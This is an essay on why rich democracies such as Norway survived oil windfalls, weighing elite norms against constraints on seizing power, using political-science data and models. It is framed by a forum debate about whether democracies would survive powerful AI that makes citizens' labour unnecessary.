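# Norms or constraints: why democracies survive sudden wealth, and what follows for powerful AI

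## The Norway argument and the two explanations

In a democracy, citizens choose governments in competitive elections, and governments leave office when they lose. Political scientists and game theorists disagree about why a defeated government leaves, since it still commands the police and the army just after losing. Oil makes this harder to explain because whoever holds office also controls a great deal of money that doesn't come from taxpayers. Norway is the hopeful case, a settled democracy that grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011) note that people often cite it as the prime example of high growth and low income inequality despite vast natural resources.

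Perhaps Norway's leaders did not want to seize power, or perhaps other people would have stopped anyone who tried. Either explanation fits what happened in Norway, but which one is right matters a great deal for a country where people can no longer stop a seizure of power. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect such countries to exist, because they expect states to stop needing most of their citizens as workers, soldiers or officials.

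### An argument in a comment thread

The dispute took this form in September 2025, in the comments under Rose Hadshar's *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* (2025), a set of working notes on the forum LessWrong. In the notes, Hadshar tries to sort out what people mean when they worry that AI will leave most power in very few hands. She is a researcher at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and Qureshi interviewed her that December.

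One commenter held that democracy exists mainly because rulers need people for skilled work and for fighting wars. If rulers stopped needing them, most people would lose their claim on money and power. On this view, promises of a basic income do not help, because by then nobody strong enough to provide one will have a reason to.

Another commenter granted that this explains quite well how democracies arose and what happens in poor countries, but doubted whether it carries over to places with enough for everyone to be fairly rich, where a coup has less to offer people who already have most of what they want. The commenter cited Norway, which, as far as they knew, had not become significantly more authoritarian when the oil money came. They predicted that even if resource rents grew to 95% of Norway's GDP, the country would remain a democracy and would redistribute enough that a person in its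 poorest tenth would be better off than a person in the richest tenth of any major Western country today.

In economics, rent is income from controlling a scarce asset, beyond what it takes to keep the asset in production. If a barrel of oil costs 20 dollars to produce, including normal profit, and sells for 70, the rent is 50 dollars. Oil rents are the standard example of windfall wealth, a large income that arrives without a matching rise in citizens' work.

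A 95% share is more extreme than it may look. If the rest of the Norwegian economy stayed the same size, national income would have to be twenty times what Norwegians produce without the oil. A country can also reach a high share by having little else, which is one reason to be careful with such ratios. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015), a review of the research on resources and politics, points out that oil exports as a share of GDP are probably too high as a measure in poor countries, which cannot afford to burn their own fuel and so export more of it. The United States produced more oil per head than Nigeria, yet Nigeria was the exporter. The commenter plainly meant a country with a great deal of oil income, rather than one with little else.

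Another commenter in the thread objected that Congo and Nigeria are much more typical of what resource wealth does. The Norway commenter replied that these were the wrong comparison, because the claim covered only countries that were rich democracies before the resource money arrived. Norway was the only such case the commenter knew of, and it was a success, but the commenter added that "obviously it's n=1". The objector later deleted the passage about Congo and Nigeria.

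The reply depends on a distinction that the research also makes, between the persistence of an existing democracy and the emergence of a new one. Oil could keep an authoritarian government from giving way to democracy, or it could push an existing democracy towards authoritarian rule, and evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other. Ross finds that most studies support the claim about authoritarian governments. Between 1960 and the time of the review, no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic. The results for existing democracies are mixed. The commenter is therefore right to set Congo aside, but this leaves only Norway, whose oil rents never came anywhere near 95% of GDP.

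### The steps, and the one in dispute

Nobody in the thread wrote the argument out in full. Something like the following is what it needs if it is to answer the worry about AI:

1. Norway was already a rich democracy when the oil income began.
2. The income was large, and Norway stayed a democracy.
3. *(The step in dispute.)* Norway stayed a democracy for reasons that would still hold if rents came to 95% of GDP and the state hardly needed its citizens' work or taxes.
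4. So a Norway living almost wholly on rents would stay a democracy and share the money.
5. Powerful AI would put other rich democracies in the position of that imagined Norway.
6. So those democracies would survive powerful AI.

Step 5 likens AI income to oil income, and that comparison needs separate support. But the Norway argument can fail earlier, at step 3, because that step makes a claim about causes and Norway is evidence only of an outcome.

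Elites are the people whose positions in government, parties, the armed forces or business would let them attempt or block a seizure of power. A seizure of power is any deliberate and unlawful taking or keeping of government, whether by officers in a coup or by elected incumbents who subvert the next election. It can be slow, as in Hadshar's example of a cabal of politicians with a ten-year plan for sliding into dictatorship. Hadshar also describes power concentrating with no one planning it, for instance because competing actors rush out extremely persuasive AI before anyone has a defence against it. That would threaten democracy too, but the Norway dispute is only about why people with a chance at power don't try to seize it.

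According to the norm account, democracy persisted in Norway because its elites did not want to seize power or believed it was wrong to do so. Oil made control of the government more valuable, but they still did not try to seize it.

On the constraint account, democracy persisted because elites expected that any attempt to end it would fail or do them more harm than good. Soldiers, officials, judges, rival parties and voters could all have refused to cooperate, even after the oil money arrived.

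A little notation shows why Norway cannot settle the matter. Suppose a leader is weighing an attempt. Let *p* be the chance that it succeeds, *B* the gain from success compared with staying inside the rules, *C* the cost of failure (prison, exile, a ruined career), and *m* the leader's own aversion to doing such a thing, measured on the same scale. The leader goes ahead only if

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* > *m*

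On the norm account, *m* is large, or *B* is close to zero because more power would bring elites little that they want. On the constraint account, *p* is small or *C* is large. Any one of these is enough to make the inequality fail, so nobody tries to gain more power.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose *B* is 100 and *C* is 50. A leader with no scruples and a 2% chance of success can expect to lose 47, and so does not try to seize power. A leader with even odds can expect to gain 25, but does not try either if that leader's scruples weigh 120. If success becomes certain, the cost of failure no longer matters and the condition becomes *B* > *m*. The leader without scruples then seizes power for a gain of 100, and the leader with scruples still does not.

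Making the prize bigger is a separate change from removing the obstacles. If *B* is ten times larger and the odds stay the same, the unscrupulous leader expects to lose 29 and still stays put, while the scrupulous one expects to gain 475, far more than 120, and goes ahead. A large enough prize can outweigh any finite scruples, and it can outweigh long odds too. For step 3 to survive on the norm account, elites need either scruples that no prize can outweigh or wants so nearly satisfied that *B* stays small however large the rents become.

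Oil made power in Norway more valuable to seize, but it did much less to the obstacles to seizing it. Most of those obstacles would also remain in the imagined Norway at 95%. Citizens there would lose part of their leverage, which is whatever they can withhold that rulers need, because the state could do without their taxes. But people would still staff the army, the ministries and the oil platforms, and if the country stayed democratic, a defender of the constraint account could point to them as the reason. The commenter who began the exchange and the one who brought up Congo were both worried about a world where citizens had lost that leverage too, and Norway has never been close to that, with or without oil. The second commenter expected AI to remove the threat of popular revolt and people's ability to sabotage logistics, and was pessimistic about how people treat others when they have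 no backlash to fear.

### How oil money could do harm

The resource curse is the claim that resource wealth harms a country's government or economy; here the concern is harm to its democracy. According to Ross, only petroleum has a consistent statistical link with less democracy. Researchers usually explain the link through taxes, patronage and repression.

Taxes give citizens a reason to pay attention to their government. When an undemocratic government raises them, people often demand a say in return. A government with oil income can keep taxes low and face fewer such demands. Ross describes one of the rare field experiments on this, which Paler ran with 1,863 villagers in the Blora district of Indonesia. The taxation condition led villagers to monitor public officials more, but the windfall condition did not. This is good evidence that the source of public money affects how closely people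 watch it, though monitoring local officials is very different from defending a constitution. Similarly, in McGuirk's survey data from 15 African countries, people perceived weaker tax enforcement and demanded democratic government less where resource rents rose, though these are correlations.

With enough revenue, incumbents can use jobs, favours and public services to buy off more of the people who might otherwise oppose them. Who receives the money seems to depend on the regime. Morrison found that non-tax revenue was associated with higher social spending in autocracies and lower taxes on elites in democracies, and that it made both kinds of regime more stable. In Brazil, which holds competitive elections, Caselli and Michaels found that municipalities spent more on public goods and services when their oil revenue rose, but that much of the money went missing. Ross thinks it most likely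 went to patronage and embezzlement by top officials.

Oil revenue can also pay for police, surveillance, and an army comfortable enough to stay loyal in an uprising. Ross discusses this as something oil-rich autocrats do. An elected government that wanted to do this would first need officers willing to take the money and carry out the orders.

All of this assumes that the rent reaches the rulers. Ross found that oil states were as likely as other states to become democratic between 1960 and 1979, but that after 1979 states without oil were almost three times as likely to do so as states with it. Ross's explanation is that developing countries had by then nationalised their oil industries, so their leaders received rents that foreign companies used to take.

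The usual model of these effects assumes that rulers already wanted to stay in power and that resource wealth gives them the means without changing their preferences. In a rival group of models, the wealth makes office itself more valuable, so rulers invest more in keeping it. In the notation above, wealth raises *p* in the usual model and *B* in the rival models. Neither, as Ross describes them, gives *m* a role. The resource curse literature is therefore mostly about constraints and the value of office, and a believer in the norm account could fairly object that it assumes a kind of ruler Norway may not have had.

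### Written rules and enforcement

Some countries escape the resource curse, and a common explanation is that they had good institutions before the money came. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik made an influential version of this argument about economic growth in 2006. They argued that resource wealth lowers national income where institutions are "grabber friendly" and raises it where they are "producer friendly". This explanation doesn't decide between the two accounts of Norway, because the word "institutions" covers two things.

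Formal institutions are written rules and the bodies they set up, such as a constitution, an election law, courts, and a statute on who may spend the oil money. Enforcement is what people do when somebody breaks the rules. A court can declare an election result valid, but the ruling removes a defeated minister only if officials stop taking the minister's instructions, the treasury stops paying, and the police decline to arrest the winner. Written rules still matter in themselves because they let everyone know at once what counts as a violation, but they depend on people to enforce them.

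Windfalls can also damage the rules meant to manage them. Ross cites his earlier research on politicians who dismantled well-functioning institutions for governing a natural resource in order to get at the rents, and concludes that a windfall may destroy the institutions a country needs to escape the curse. It is unclear how often this happens. Some studies that account for oil's positive effect on incomes find no harm to most measures of institutional quality, though the harm to democracy remains.

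Hadshar, building on Nora Ammann's ideas, draws a similar line between rules and enforcement. Laws and elections are formal checks on power. Checks on hard power exist because many different actors have capital, earning power and military force, and so can restrain one another. Hadshar adds soft checks, such as access to information and the tendency of truth to convince people better than lies. Losing one kind of check makes the others easier to erode, and Hadshar is much more worried about law and elections once a few actors hold the hard power and the ability to make sense of events. Formal checks might also fail without an attack, if change came too fast for the election cycle or companies became far more capable than governments. These are notes towards a theory, and Hadshar doesn't test them. But we would expect formal checks to depend on the others in this way if written rules work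 because people could refuse to go along with those who break them.

A Norwegian officer ordered to close the parliament might refuse because the order is wrong, or because the other officers will probably refuse too and anyone who obeys will face a court martial. Either way, the refusal constrains the minister who gave the order.

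## The norm account of democratic stability

People say an officer who refuses an order is following a norm, whether the officer refuses because the order is wrong or because officers in that country don't do such things. They also speak of democratic norms when a leader simply doesn't want more power. The norm account of Norway could rest on any of these motives. They lead to the same conduct in normal times, but to different conduct once a politician learns that nobody would resist.

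### Three politicians

A prime minister who took the job out of duty, finds it exhausting and looks forward to going home may have no desire for unchecked power. In that case *B*, the gain from seizing it, is close to zero. Learning that nobody would resist would not change the prime minister's decision to leave, because fear of resistance was never the reason for it. But *B* includes everything a leader could do with power, and a prime minister who is indifferent to office may still care a great deal about keeping the country out of a war that the opposition wants to join.

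Now imagine a president who badly wants a third term that the constitution forbids and is sure of governing better than any successor, but still leaves because staying would rob the voters of their choice. The aversion to seizing power, *m*, restrains this president. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) describes moral norms in much this way in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*. People's allegiance to them tends not to depend on what others do, and "I did it because others did it" is no excuse for breaking them. The president would therefore still leave after learning that nobody would resist. Some temptations may nevertheless overcome the president's scruples, since people sometimes break norms that they hold unconditionally.

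Finally, imagine a party leader who concedes every lost election because party leaders in that country always do, and who would think it foolish to be the only one. Bicchieri keeps the term "social norm" for rules that people follow on conditions like these. In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Bicchieri gives a formal definition. A rule for some type of situation is a social norm in a population if enough people know that the rule exists and applies there, and prefer to follow it provided they believe that:

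- enough other people follow the rule in such situations; and
- enough other people expect them to follow it too (some individuals also need to believe that those others may punish or reward them).

By this definition, a social norm can exist while nobody follows it, because the people who would be willing to follow it don't believe that enough others are.

Bicchieri has in mind situations where interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating. Two parties that take turns in office are in such a situation. A party that cares only about office would most like to stay on after losing while its rival leaves when it loses, whereas a party that follows the norm would most like both to leave when they lose. But if its rival would not leave, the norm-following party would prefer that neither did, and its worst outcome is to be the only one that leaves.

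If this party leader needs the threat of punishment to concede, learning that nobody would resist removes the reason to do so. If the leader needs only to believe that others keep the rule and expect the same in return, the effect depends on whether those others are indifferent or just powerless to resist. Citizens who have lost their leverage can still think that the leader ought to go, and then both of Bicchieri's conditions may still hold.

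It would be hard to find out in advance which of the three a real politician is. Bicchieri imagines asking a habitually truthful person whether they would keep telling the truth in a world where everyone else lied. The person may well realize for the first time that they would not. Similarly, a Norwegian minister could sincerely but wrongly believe that they would concede an election even if other politicians did not.

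Some evidence also suggests that conditional norms are the more common kind. According to Bicchieri, many studies in social psychology fail to find a correlation between what people personally believe they ought to do and what they do, even for honesty. What people think their group believes predicts their behaviour more reliably. Bicchieri allows that people have internalised some prohibitions, such as the one on gratuitous harm, so thoroughly that breaking them hardly occurs to anyone. Whether people treat the prohibition on coups more like the one on lying or the one on gratuitous harm probably varies from country to country. For the norm account to explain Norway's stability, Norwegians must treat it like the one on gratuitous harm.

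### Toleration and forbearance

The best-known recent version of the norm account concerns how rival parties treat each other. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, the political scientists who wrote *How Democracies Die* (2018), set it out in an article for the AFT, an American teachers' union. They consider two norms essential. Mutual toleration means accepting that one's rivals are loyal citizens with an equal right to govern, and forbearance means not using a legal power to the full. For example, an American president with a majority in Congress could lawfully enlarge the Supreme Court and fill the new seats with allies, and the Senate could lawfully block every nomination to the cabinet. They argue that if politicians routinely did such things, a democracy would spiral into a fight to the death, even if no one broke the law at the start.

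They argue for the importance of norms largely by citing constitutions that failed without them. In The New Republic they point out that Argentina took two thirds of the text of its 1853 constitution from the US one, and still had military coups in 1930 and 1943. The Philippines adopted a close copy in 1935, which Ferdinand Marcos got rid of with little difficulty after declaring martial law in 1972. These cases are good evidence that a text is not enough, but weaker evidence that norms were what was missing. A defender of the constraint account would say that Marcos had the army and nobody else could stop him.

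Levitsky and Ziblatt's norms are also more conditional than the word "norm" may suggest. They think politicians abandon forbearance once they stop tolerating their rivals, because people who see their opponents as an existential threat are tempted to use any means against them. In their view, parties accept defeat only if they feel sure that losing will not ruin them and believe they have a reasonable chance of winning later. Both are beliefs about consequences, so even a party without scruples could concede on these grounds. Oil money could weaken both beliefs, since a winner who controls it has more means to ruin the losers or keep them out of power.

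American history suggests that toleration among politicians is not the same as commitment to democracy. Levitsky and Ziblatt acknowledge that the two parties came to tolerate each other only after the Republicans had abandoned Reconstruction, the attempt after the Civil War to build a multiracial democracy in the South. Southern Democrats then took the vote from Black citizens, whose turnout in the South fell from 61% in 1880 to 2% in 1912. The political theorist Corey Robin (2018) objects on similar grounds in *Democracy is Norm Erosion* that forbearance only sometimes serves democracy, so the erosion of a norm is not bad in itself. Ziblatt grants part of this in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, saying that democracy cannot succeed if people stick to every current norm. In a country with a windfall, the worry would be that elites tolerate one another but share the money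 only among themselves.

### Whose beliefs count

In *Polyarchy* (1971), Robert Dahl argued that the beliefs of political activists, including leaders, matter more to the fate of a regime than the beliefs of the public. Activists are more likely to have worked-out political beliefs and to act on them, and they have more influence over events. In *Democracies and Dictatorships in Latin America* (2013), Scott Mainwaring and Aníbal Pérez-Liñán note that large numbers of citizens in many of the region's democracies tell pollsters they are indifferent to democracy. These democracies have lasted anyway, which fits Dahl's argument because it suggests that their survival does not depend on public enthusiasm.

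If Dahl is right, a survey showing that Norwegians love democracy does little to explain why Norway remained a democracy. The norm account would need evidence about elites, who may number only a few hundred or a few thousand. It would also be more fragile than it sounds, because a group that small can change its membership within a few elections.

### Latin America since 1945

Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán (2013), in *Democratic Breakdown and Survival*, tried to measure the norms of this kind of person across twenty Latin American countries. They classify a regime as competitive if it is democratic or semi-democratic. Between 1945 and 2005, the countries had a combined 644 years of competitive government. They report 26 breakdowns in their fuller Spanish account, Pérez-Liñán and Mainwaring (2014), *La supervivencia de la democracia en América Latina (1945-2005)*. About 9.3% of competitive regimes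 broke down each year before 1978, compared with 0.8% from 1978 onward.

In their terms, an actor has a normative preference for democracy if it values democracy for its own sake, above any particular policy, and will accept policy losses to defend it. This is closest to the president with scruples. Nineteen research assistants wrote country reports that averaged 83 single-spaced pages. They identified the most powerful actors in each presidential term, usually three to seven, and assessed 1,460 in all. Most were presidents, parties and armed forces, with some unions, business associations and guerrilla groups.

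Since many politicians pay lip service to democracy, the assistants mainly looked for evidence against a commitment to it. The rules listed ten kinds of hostile behaviour, including attacking courts or legislatures as institutions, questioning democratic procedures when they produced an unwelcome result, claiming to be the people's only representative, and being willing to subvert the constitution. An actor who did none of the ten scored 1, an ambiguous actor scored 0.5, and an actor who clearly did any of them scored 0.

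The assistants scored radicalism separately. They counted actors as radical if they demanded left-wing or right-wing policies immediately, refused to compromise on such policies already in place, or were willing to break the law for the sake of policy. They also counted governments that deliberately did serious harm to others and groups that used violence over policy. Averaging the scores gives roughly the share of a country's powerful actors who were committed to democracy in a given year and the share who were radical.

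The statistical model is a survival model with one observation per regime per year. If *h* is the chance that a competitive regime breaks down in a given year, *r* the share of radical actors and *d* the share committed to democracy, the estimate is

log[*h*/(1 − *h*)] = constant + 3.05*r* − 3.69*d* + other factors

The other factors include income, economic growth, the size of the industrial workforce, dependence on oil and minerals, the number of parties, presidential powers, United States policy, the age of the regime and how democratic the rest of the region was.

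A coefficient of −3.69 means that going from no committed actors to all of them divides the odds of a breakdown by about 40. If one powerful actor in five changes from indifference to commitment, the odds roughly halve. These effects are very large but also very uncertain. The standard error implies a 95% range of about 2 to 800 for the factor of 40, which is unsurprising with 14 coefficients estimated from 26 breakdowns.

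Pérez-Liñán and Mainwaring also use the estimates to calculate how long a regime would be expected to last, holding the other factors at their averages. A regime whose powerful actors were all radical and uncommitted would face a 79.6% chance of breaking down each year and last about one year. If the actors were moderate but still uncommitted, the risk would fall to 15.6% and the expected lifetime would rise to six years. If they were all committed as well, the risk would be 0.5% and the expected lifetime more than two hundred years. The 2013 article has a more dramatic comparison for the period after 1978, with a yearly risk of 17% at one extreme and 0.04% at the other, but it changes radicalism and commitment together. Radicalism raises the stakes of losing but is not a norm in any of the three senses, so the whole drop from 17% to 0.04% should not be attributed to norms.

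Income did not predict survival. Argentina had an income of $6,857 per head (in 2000 dollars) when its democracy broke down in 1976, while Costa Rica had $1,836 in 1949, at the start of a competitive regime that has lasted for generations. The income terms remain statistically insignificant even in a model without preferences and radicalism, though there they narrowly miss the usual threshold. They imply a risk of breakdown that falls until income reaches about $4,000 per head and then rises, contrary to the expectation that each increase in income makes a democracy safer.

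This result doesn't carry over easily to Norway, which was already much richer when its oil income began than Argentina was in 1976. Pérez-Liñán and Mainwaring accept that breakdowns become very unlikely above some high level of income, as studies of larger samples have found. They start by assuming that most actors in highly developed countries are moderate and value democracy for itself. They say their analysis verifies this assumption, but Latin American data can hardly test whether it holds in very rich countries, and the norm account of Norway depends on it holding there.

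Dependence on oil and minerals had no significant effect either, though the estimate was in the direction of fewer breakdowns. Only Bolivia, Chile, Venezuela and, from 1973, Ecuador counted as dependent, so the analysis could have missed a real effect in either direction.

A democratic neighbourhood, however, lowered the risk considerably. Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán suggest that democratic ideals spread between neighbours, which would fit the norm account. But they also mention that the Organization of American States adopted legal rules to protect elected governments, and such outside pressure is a constraint.

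### Whether the measure is circular

An obvious objection to this research is that its reasoning can be circular. If we infer that a party lacked commitment to democracy from its support for a coup, we cannot then use that lack of commitment to explain the support.

Pérez-Liñán and Mainwaring reply that actors' beliefs do not always match the outcome. Actors committed to democracy sometimes lose to stronger opponents, and uncommitted actors sometimes support a democracy because it suits them. To keep the two measurements separate, the assistants who scored the actors did not classify the regimes. The scores were also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.84 from one period to the next, so they do not seem to have shifted with every crisis.

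The best evidence offered for the norm account is the timing of a change in attitudes in Argentina. From the late 1920s to 1976, few powerful actors there valued democracy for its own sake, and parties, unions and business groups repeatedly helped to bring down elected governments. In 1966 the Peronists and the unions supported a coup against a president from the rival Radical party. Attitudes changed after the military took power in 1976 and before democracy returned in 1983, so the stability of the new democracy cannot have caused the change.

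This answers the charge of pure circularity, but some circularity remains. Two of the ten listed behaviours, willingness to subvert the constitution and acceptance of fraud or violence, are very close to the event the model predicts. The assistants also relied on historians who knew which parties had ended up supporting coups and may have paid more attention to those parties' earlier hostile remarks. Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán acknowledge the related problem that a regime already in crisis may drive actors to become radical or to suppress their democratic preferences. They answer it with historical cases like Argentina and leave a full statistical treatment to their book. It seems safe to say that the scores measure something real that often comes before a breakdown, but much less safe to attribute the fortyfold difference in the odds to belief alone.

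### What a concession costs

The other objection would apply even if we had perfect data on what politicians say and do. If a seizure of power would fail anyway, politicians give up nothing by professing loyalty to democracy or by acting on it.

Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán answer that some signals of commitment are credible because they require a sacrifice. A candidate who concedes an election gives up office, and a government that accepts defeat in the legislature gives up a policy it wanted. But these are sacrifices only if the candidate or government could have kept what it gave up. In the notation from the Norwegian case, a leader who does not attempt to seize power shows only that *m* is at least *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. With the invented numbers used there, a leader who concedes despite an even chance of seizing power successfully shows real scruples, but even a leader without scruples would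 concede if the chance were 2%.

The informative cases are therefore those where a coup attempt might have succeeded. Argentina after 1983 seems to be one. Average real wages fell by 35% between 1984 and 1992, and there was also hyperinflation, yet the unions never mobilised for a coup. When democracy came under serious threat in the late 1980s, the unions and the main parties mobilised to protect it. This is better evidence for the norm account than abstaining from a coup, because defending a regime takes effort even when the attack on it would have failed.

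Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán argue that self-interest can explain why Argentines abandoned a destructive dictatorship but not why they stuck with a badly performing democracy for two decades. Self-interest could explain more than they allow. People who remember what the last military government did may expect the next one to be worse than any recession, in which case *B* is negative for them and they would oppose it even without scruples. The behaviour of business groups is harder to explain by self-interest. They had often conspired against elected governments before 1976 and presumably had less to fear from the army than unions did, yet they supported democracy after 1983, even when share prices fell by 65%.

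The year 1977 offers another possible test. Seventeen of the twenty countries were dictatorships, so an ambitious officer could see many successful coups in the region. Only Colombia, Costa Rica and Venezuela had competitive regimes, and around that time the actors in competitive regimes were more committed to democracy and less radical than at any other point in the period. Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán infer that in a hostile environment only countries with moderate and committed actors stayed competitive. But three countries are a small sample, and Costa Rica had abolished its army in the late 1940s, which is about as strong a constraint on military coups as a country can have. Pérez-Liñán and Mainwaring also point out that competitive regimes promote democratic values and restrain radical groups, so enforcement may have produced some of the commitment.

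## Whether great wealth makes seizing power less attractive

The commenter who expected Norway to stay a democracy at 95% rents relied on the satiation argument, the claim that seizing power loses its appeal once people are rich enough to have most of what they want. On this argument, wealth reduces *B*, the gain from seizing power in the notation from the Norwegian case.

Like the norm account, the argument concerns what elites want, but it involves neither a norm nor an external constraint. A satiated general may see nothing wrong with coups and may not care what other officers do. Like the prime minister who looks forward to going home, the general would not attempt a coup even if nobody could resist. But satiation would no longer restrain the general after losing a fortune or beginning to want something that money can't buy, whereas moral scruples could survive both changes.

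### From Lipset to Przeworski

The sociologist Lipset argued in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959) that the richer a nation is, the better its chances of sustaining democracy. A year later he gave a reason, quoted in *Anxieties of Democracy and Distribution*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council. If a country is so rich that redistribution makes little difference to people, they can accept that it doesn't matter much who governs. But if major groups would lose a great deal by losing office, they will use any means to keep it.

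The political scientists Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, turned this into an argument with identifiable premises:

1. Political forces compete over the division of national income. They can obey election results, in which case each expects some share, or fight for a dictatorship.
2. The fight is costly, and the winner takes all the income.
3. An extra dollar is worth less to people who already have more. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility.
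4. So taking everything instead of a share adds less to the winner's well-being in a rich country.
5. Fighting also destroys capital, such as factories, and a rich country takes longer to recover from the loss.
6. So a fight for dictatorship is less attractive in a rich country.

Only the smaller gain is satiation. The slower recovery makes fighting more expensive, which would deter even somebody with an unlimited appetite for money.

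### How often democracies fell

Przeworski and Limongi offered the argument as an intuitive story to explain a pattern they found in how often democracies fell at different levels of income. They classified the regimes of 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990 and measured income in 1985 dollars, adjusted for purchasing power.

| Income per head | Years of democracy | Breakdowns | Yearly chance |
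|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 184 | 7 | 3.8% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 107 | 2 | 1.9% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 113 | 1 | 0.9% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Above $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0 |

At the rate in the top row, a democracy could expect to last eight years. The richest democracy to fall was Argentina's, with an income per head of $6,055 in 1975, and the only other breakdown above $5,000 was also in Argentina. Income per head stagnated or fell in 107 of the 619 years that democracies spent above $7,000, yet none of them broke down. *Capitalism, Development, and Democracy* (Przeworski 2004) extended the count to 1999. By then, 35 democracies had spent a combined 1,000 years or so above Argentina's 1975 level, and all had survived.

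The true risk of breakdown may be above zero, even though the sample contains no breakdowns. If the risk were half a percent a year, a run of 619 years without one would still happen about one time in twenty, and these years come from a few dozen countries at most. The sample also leaves out six countries that earned at least half their income from oil, so it contains no democracy whose income came mainly from rents, the kind of country the Norway argument is about.

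The later exceptions have been slow. In a more recent book, reviewed in The Common Reader's *How Democracies End*, Przeworski still thinks a collapse like Weimar Germany's is very unlikely in a rich democracy, but he regards backsliding as a real possibility. In backsliding, a party takes office lawfully and then makes it harder and harder for voters to remove it. The review gives Turkey and Venezuela as examples. Venezuela's income had passed Argentina's 1975 level by 1957, though it fell in later decades.

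Democratic backsliding is a problem for the argument because the 1997 version weighs the gain from dictatorship against the damage caused by fighting for it. An incumbent can pack a court or take over a television station without destroying any factories, so even a small gain could make the attempt worthwhile.

### Other reasons why rich democracies last

Income could also be a proxy for another cause, such as education. Przeworski and Limongi found that education helped democracies survive but that income had a much stronger effect. Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, used data going back to 1850 and a broader index of education, and the effect of income on democratic stability fell by half. They think the underlying cause is economic equality, because the rich have less to fear from voters where incomes are already similar.

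Boix and Stokes also found that income did much less to protect democracies before 1950. If satiation were the explanation, a given income should protect a democracy equally well in any decade. But there were few rich democracies before 1950. Przeworski and Limongi guess that income was only $1,474 in Germany in 1933 and $1,814 in Italy in 1922, too low for anyone to expect satiated elites.

*Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* poses a more serious challenge. It compares countries with their own past, so that lasting differences between countries cannot create the pattern, and finds that higher income does not prevent democracies from falling. Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán similarly found that income did not predict whether democracies survived in Latin America. Perhaps some countries have a history that made them both rich and democratic. Alternatively, *A Theory of Political Transitions*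 suggests that rich democracies last because their economies are more stable and coups tend to happen in recessions. This can't be the whole explanation, given the 107 years of stagnation or decline without a breakdown.

Constraints could also explain why rich democracies survive. Przeworski and Limongi describe a familiar explanation for why dictatorships fall as countries develop, in which production becomes too complex to run by command and employers begin to need their workers' active cooperation. They doubt that this explains many transitions to democracy, but it could still help protect an existing democracy. A rich country in 1970 had both satisfied elites and citizens with a great deal of leverage, so the breakdown rates alone cannot show which kept it democratic.

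Rich dictatorships offer some separate evidence, because a dictator who already has enough wealth should find power easier to give up. Boix and Stokes make this point against Przeworski and Limongi, who thought that wealth helped democracies survive but did not make dictatorships more likely to become democratic. Boix and Stokes estimate that, excluding countries under Soviet control, the yearly chance of a transition to democracy rises from 7% at an income of $1,000 to 21% at $12,000. When they also exclude oil producers, it rises from 6% to 33%.

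The first part of this result favours the satiation argument, but the argument has trouble explaining why oil makes a difference. Oil income should satisfy a ruler as well as any other income, yet rulers with oil seem to have stayed in power longer. Still, a dictator who steps down may go to prison, so staying is weak evidence that he wants power for its own sake.

### The prize grows too

Boix and Stokes also raise the simpler objection that whoever seizes power captures national income, and a rich country has more of it. Diminishing marginal utility aside, they write, being a dictator is worth much more in a wealthy country. They reject the point about slow recovery because a dictator cares about how much there is to take, not how quickly the economy returns to its old path.

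Suppose a faction receives half of national income under democracy and would receive all of it after seizing power. Seizing power would raise its income from 5 to 10 in a country with a national income of 10, and from 50 to 100 in a country with a national income of 100. How much the increase adds to the faction's well-being depends on its utility function, the formula that converts income, *c*, into well-being.

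| Utility function | Gain when national income is 10 | Gain when national income is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| *c* (linear) | 5 | 50 |
| √*c* (square root) | 0.93 | 2.93 |
| log *c* (natural logarithm) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −1/*c* | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The units differ from row to row, so gains can be compared only within a row. Marginal utility diminishes in every row except the first, but the gain falls only with −1/*c*. The prize is ten times bigger in the richer country. With the square root, each unit of it is worth about a third as much, so the gain rises. With the logarithm, each unit is worth a tenth as much, so the gain stays the same. With −1/*c*, each unit is worth only a hundredth as much, so the gain falls.

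Diminishing marginal utility alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the gain from seizing power shrinks as a country gets richer. In the standard family of utility functions, *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), the gain is proportional to national income raised to the power 1 − γ, so it shrinks only if γ is above 1, meaning that marginal utility falls proportionally faster than income rises. Even then the gain never reaches zero, so a faction that could take power without risk or loss would still do so.

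Boix and Stokes use the square root in a small model of their own. An incumbent wins an election with probability *e* and a fight with probability *r*, and the winner of an election gets a share *s* of the income. Once national income is large compared with the cost of fighting, further growth favours democracy only if

*r* < *e*√*s* + (1 − *e*)√(1 − *s*)

If election winners and losers share the income equally, the right-hand side is about 0.71. Growth then makes democracy more attractive to an incumbent with an even chance of winning the fight, and less attractive to one with an 80% chance. Boix and Stokes admit that their models are "not particularly successful", partly because growth can work against democracy for some parameter values. That possibility seems less like a flaw if the prize for seizing power really does grow.

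### What failure and freedom add

Przeworski's later work deals with this by changing the argument. In the 2004 model, the rich compare democracy, where voters tax them, with a friendly dictatorship, where the military takes a share. As in the logarithmic example, income doesn't affect the comparison, which depends only on the shares that voters and the military take.

To bring income back into the argument, Przeworski assumes that an attempt to end democracy can fail, and that capitalists who fail lose their property and have to work for a living. They then enjoy the same income less than they did as owners. Przeworski calls this assumption crucial. With it, the difference between living under democracy and living after a failed attempt grows as the country gets richer, and the rich have too much to lose to risk an attempt.

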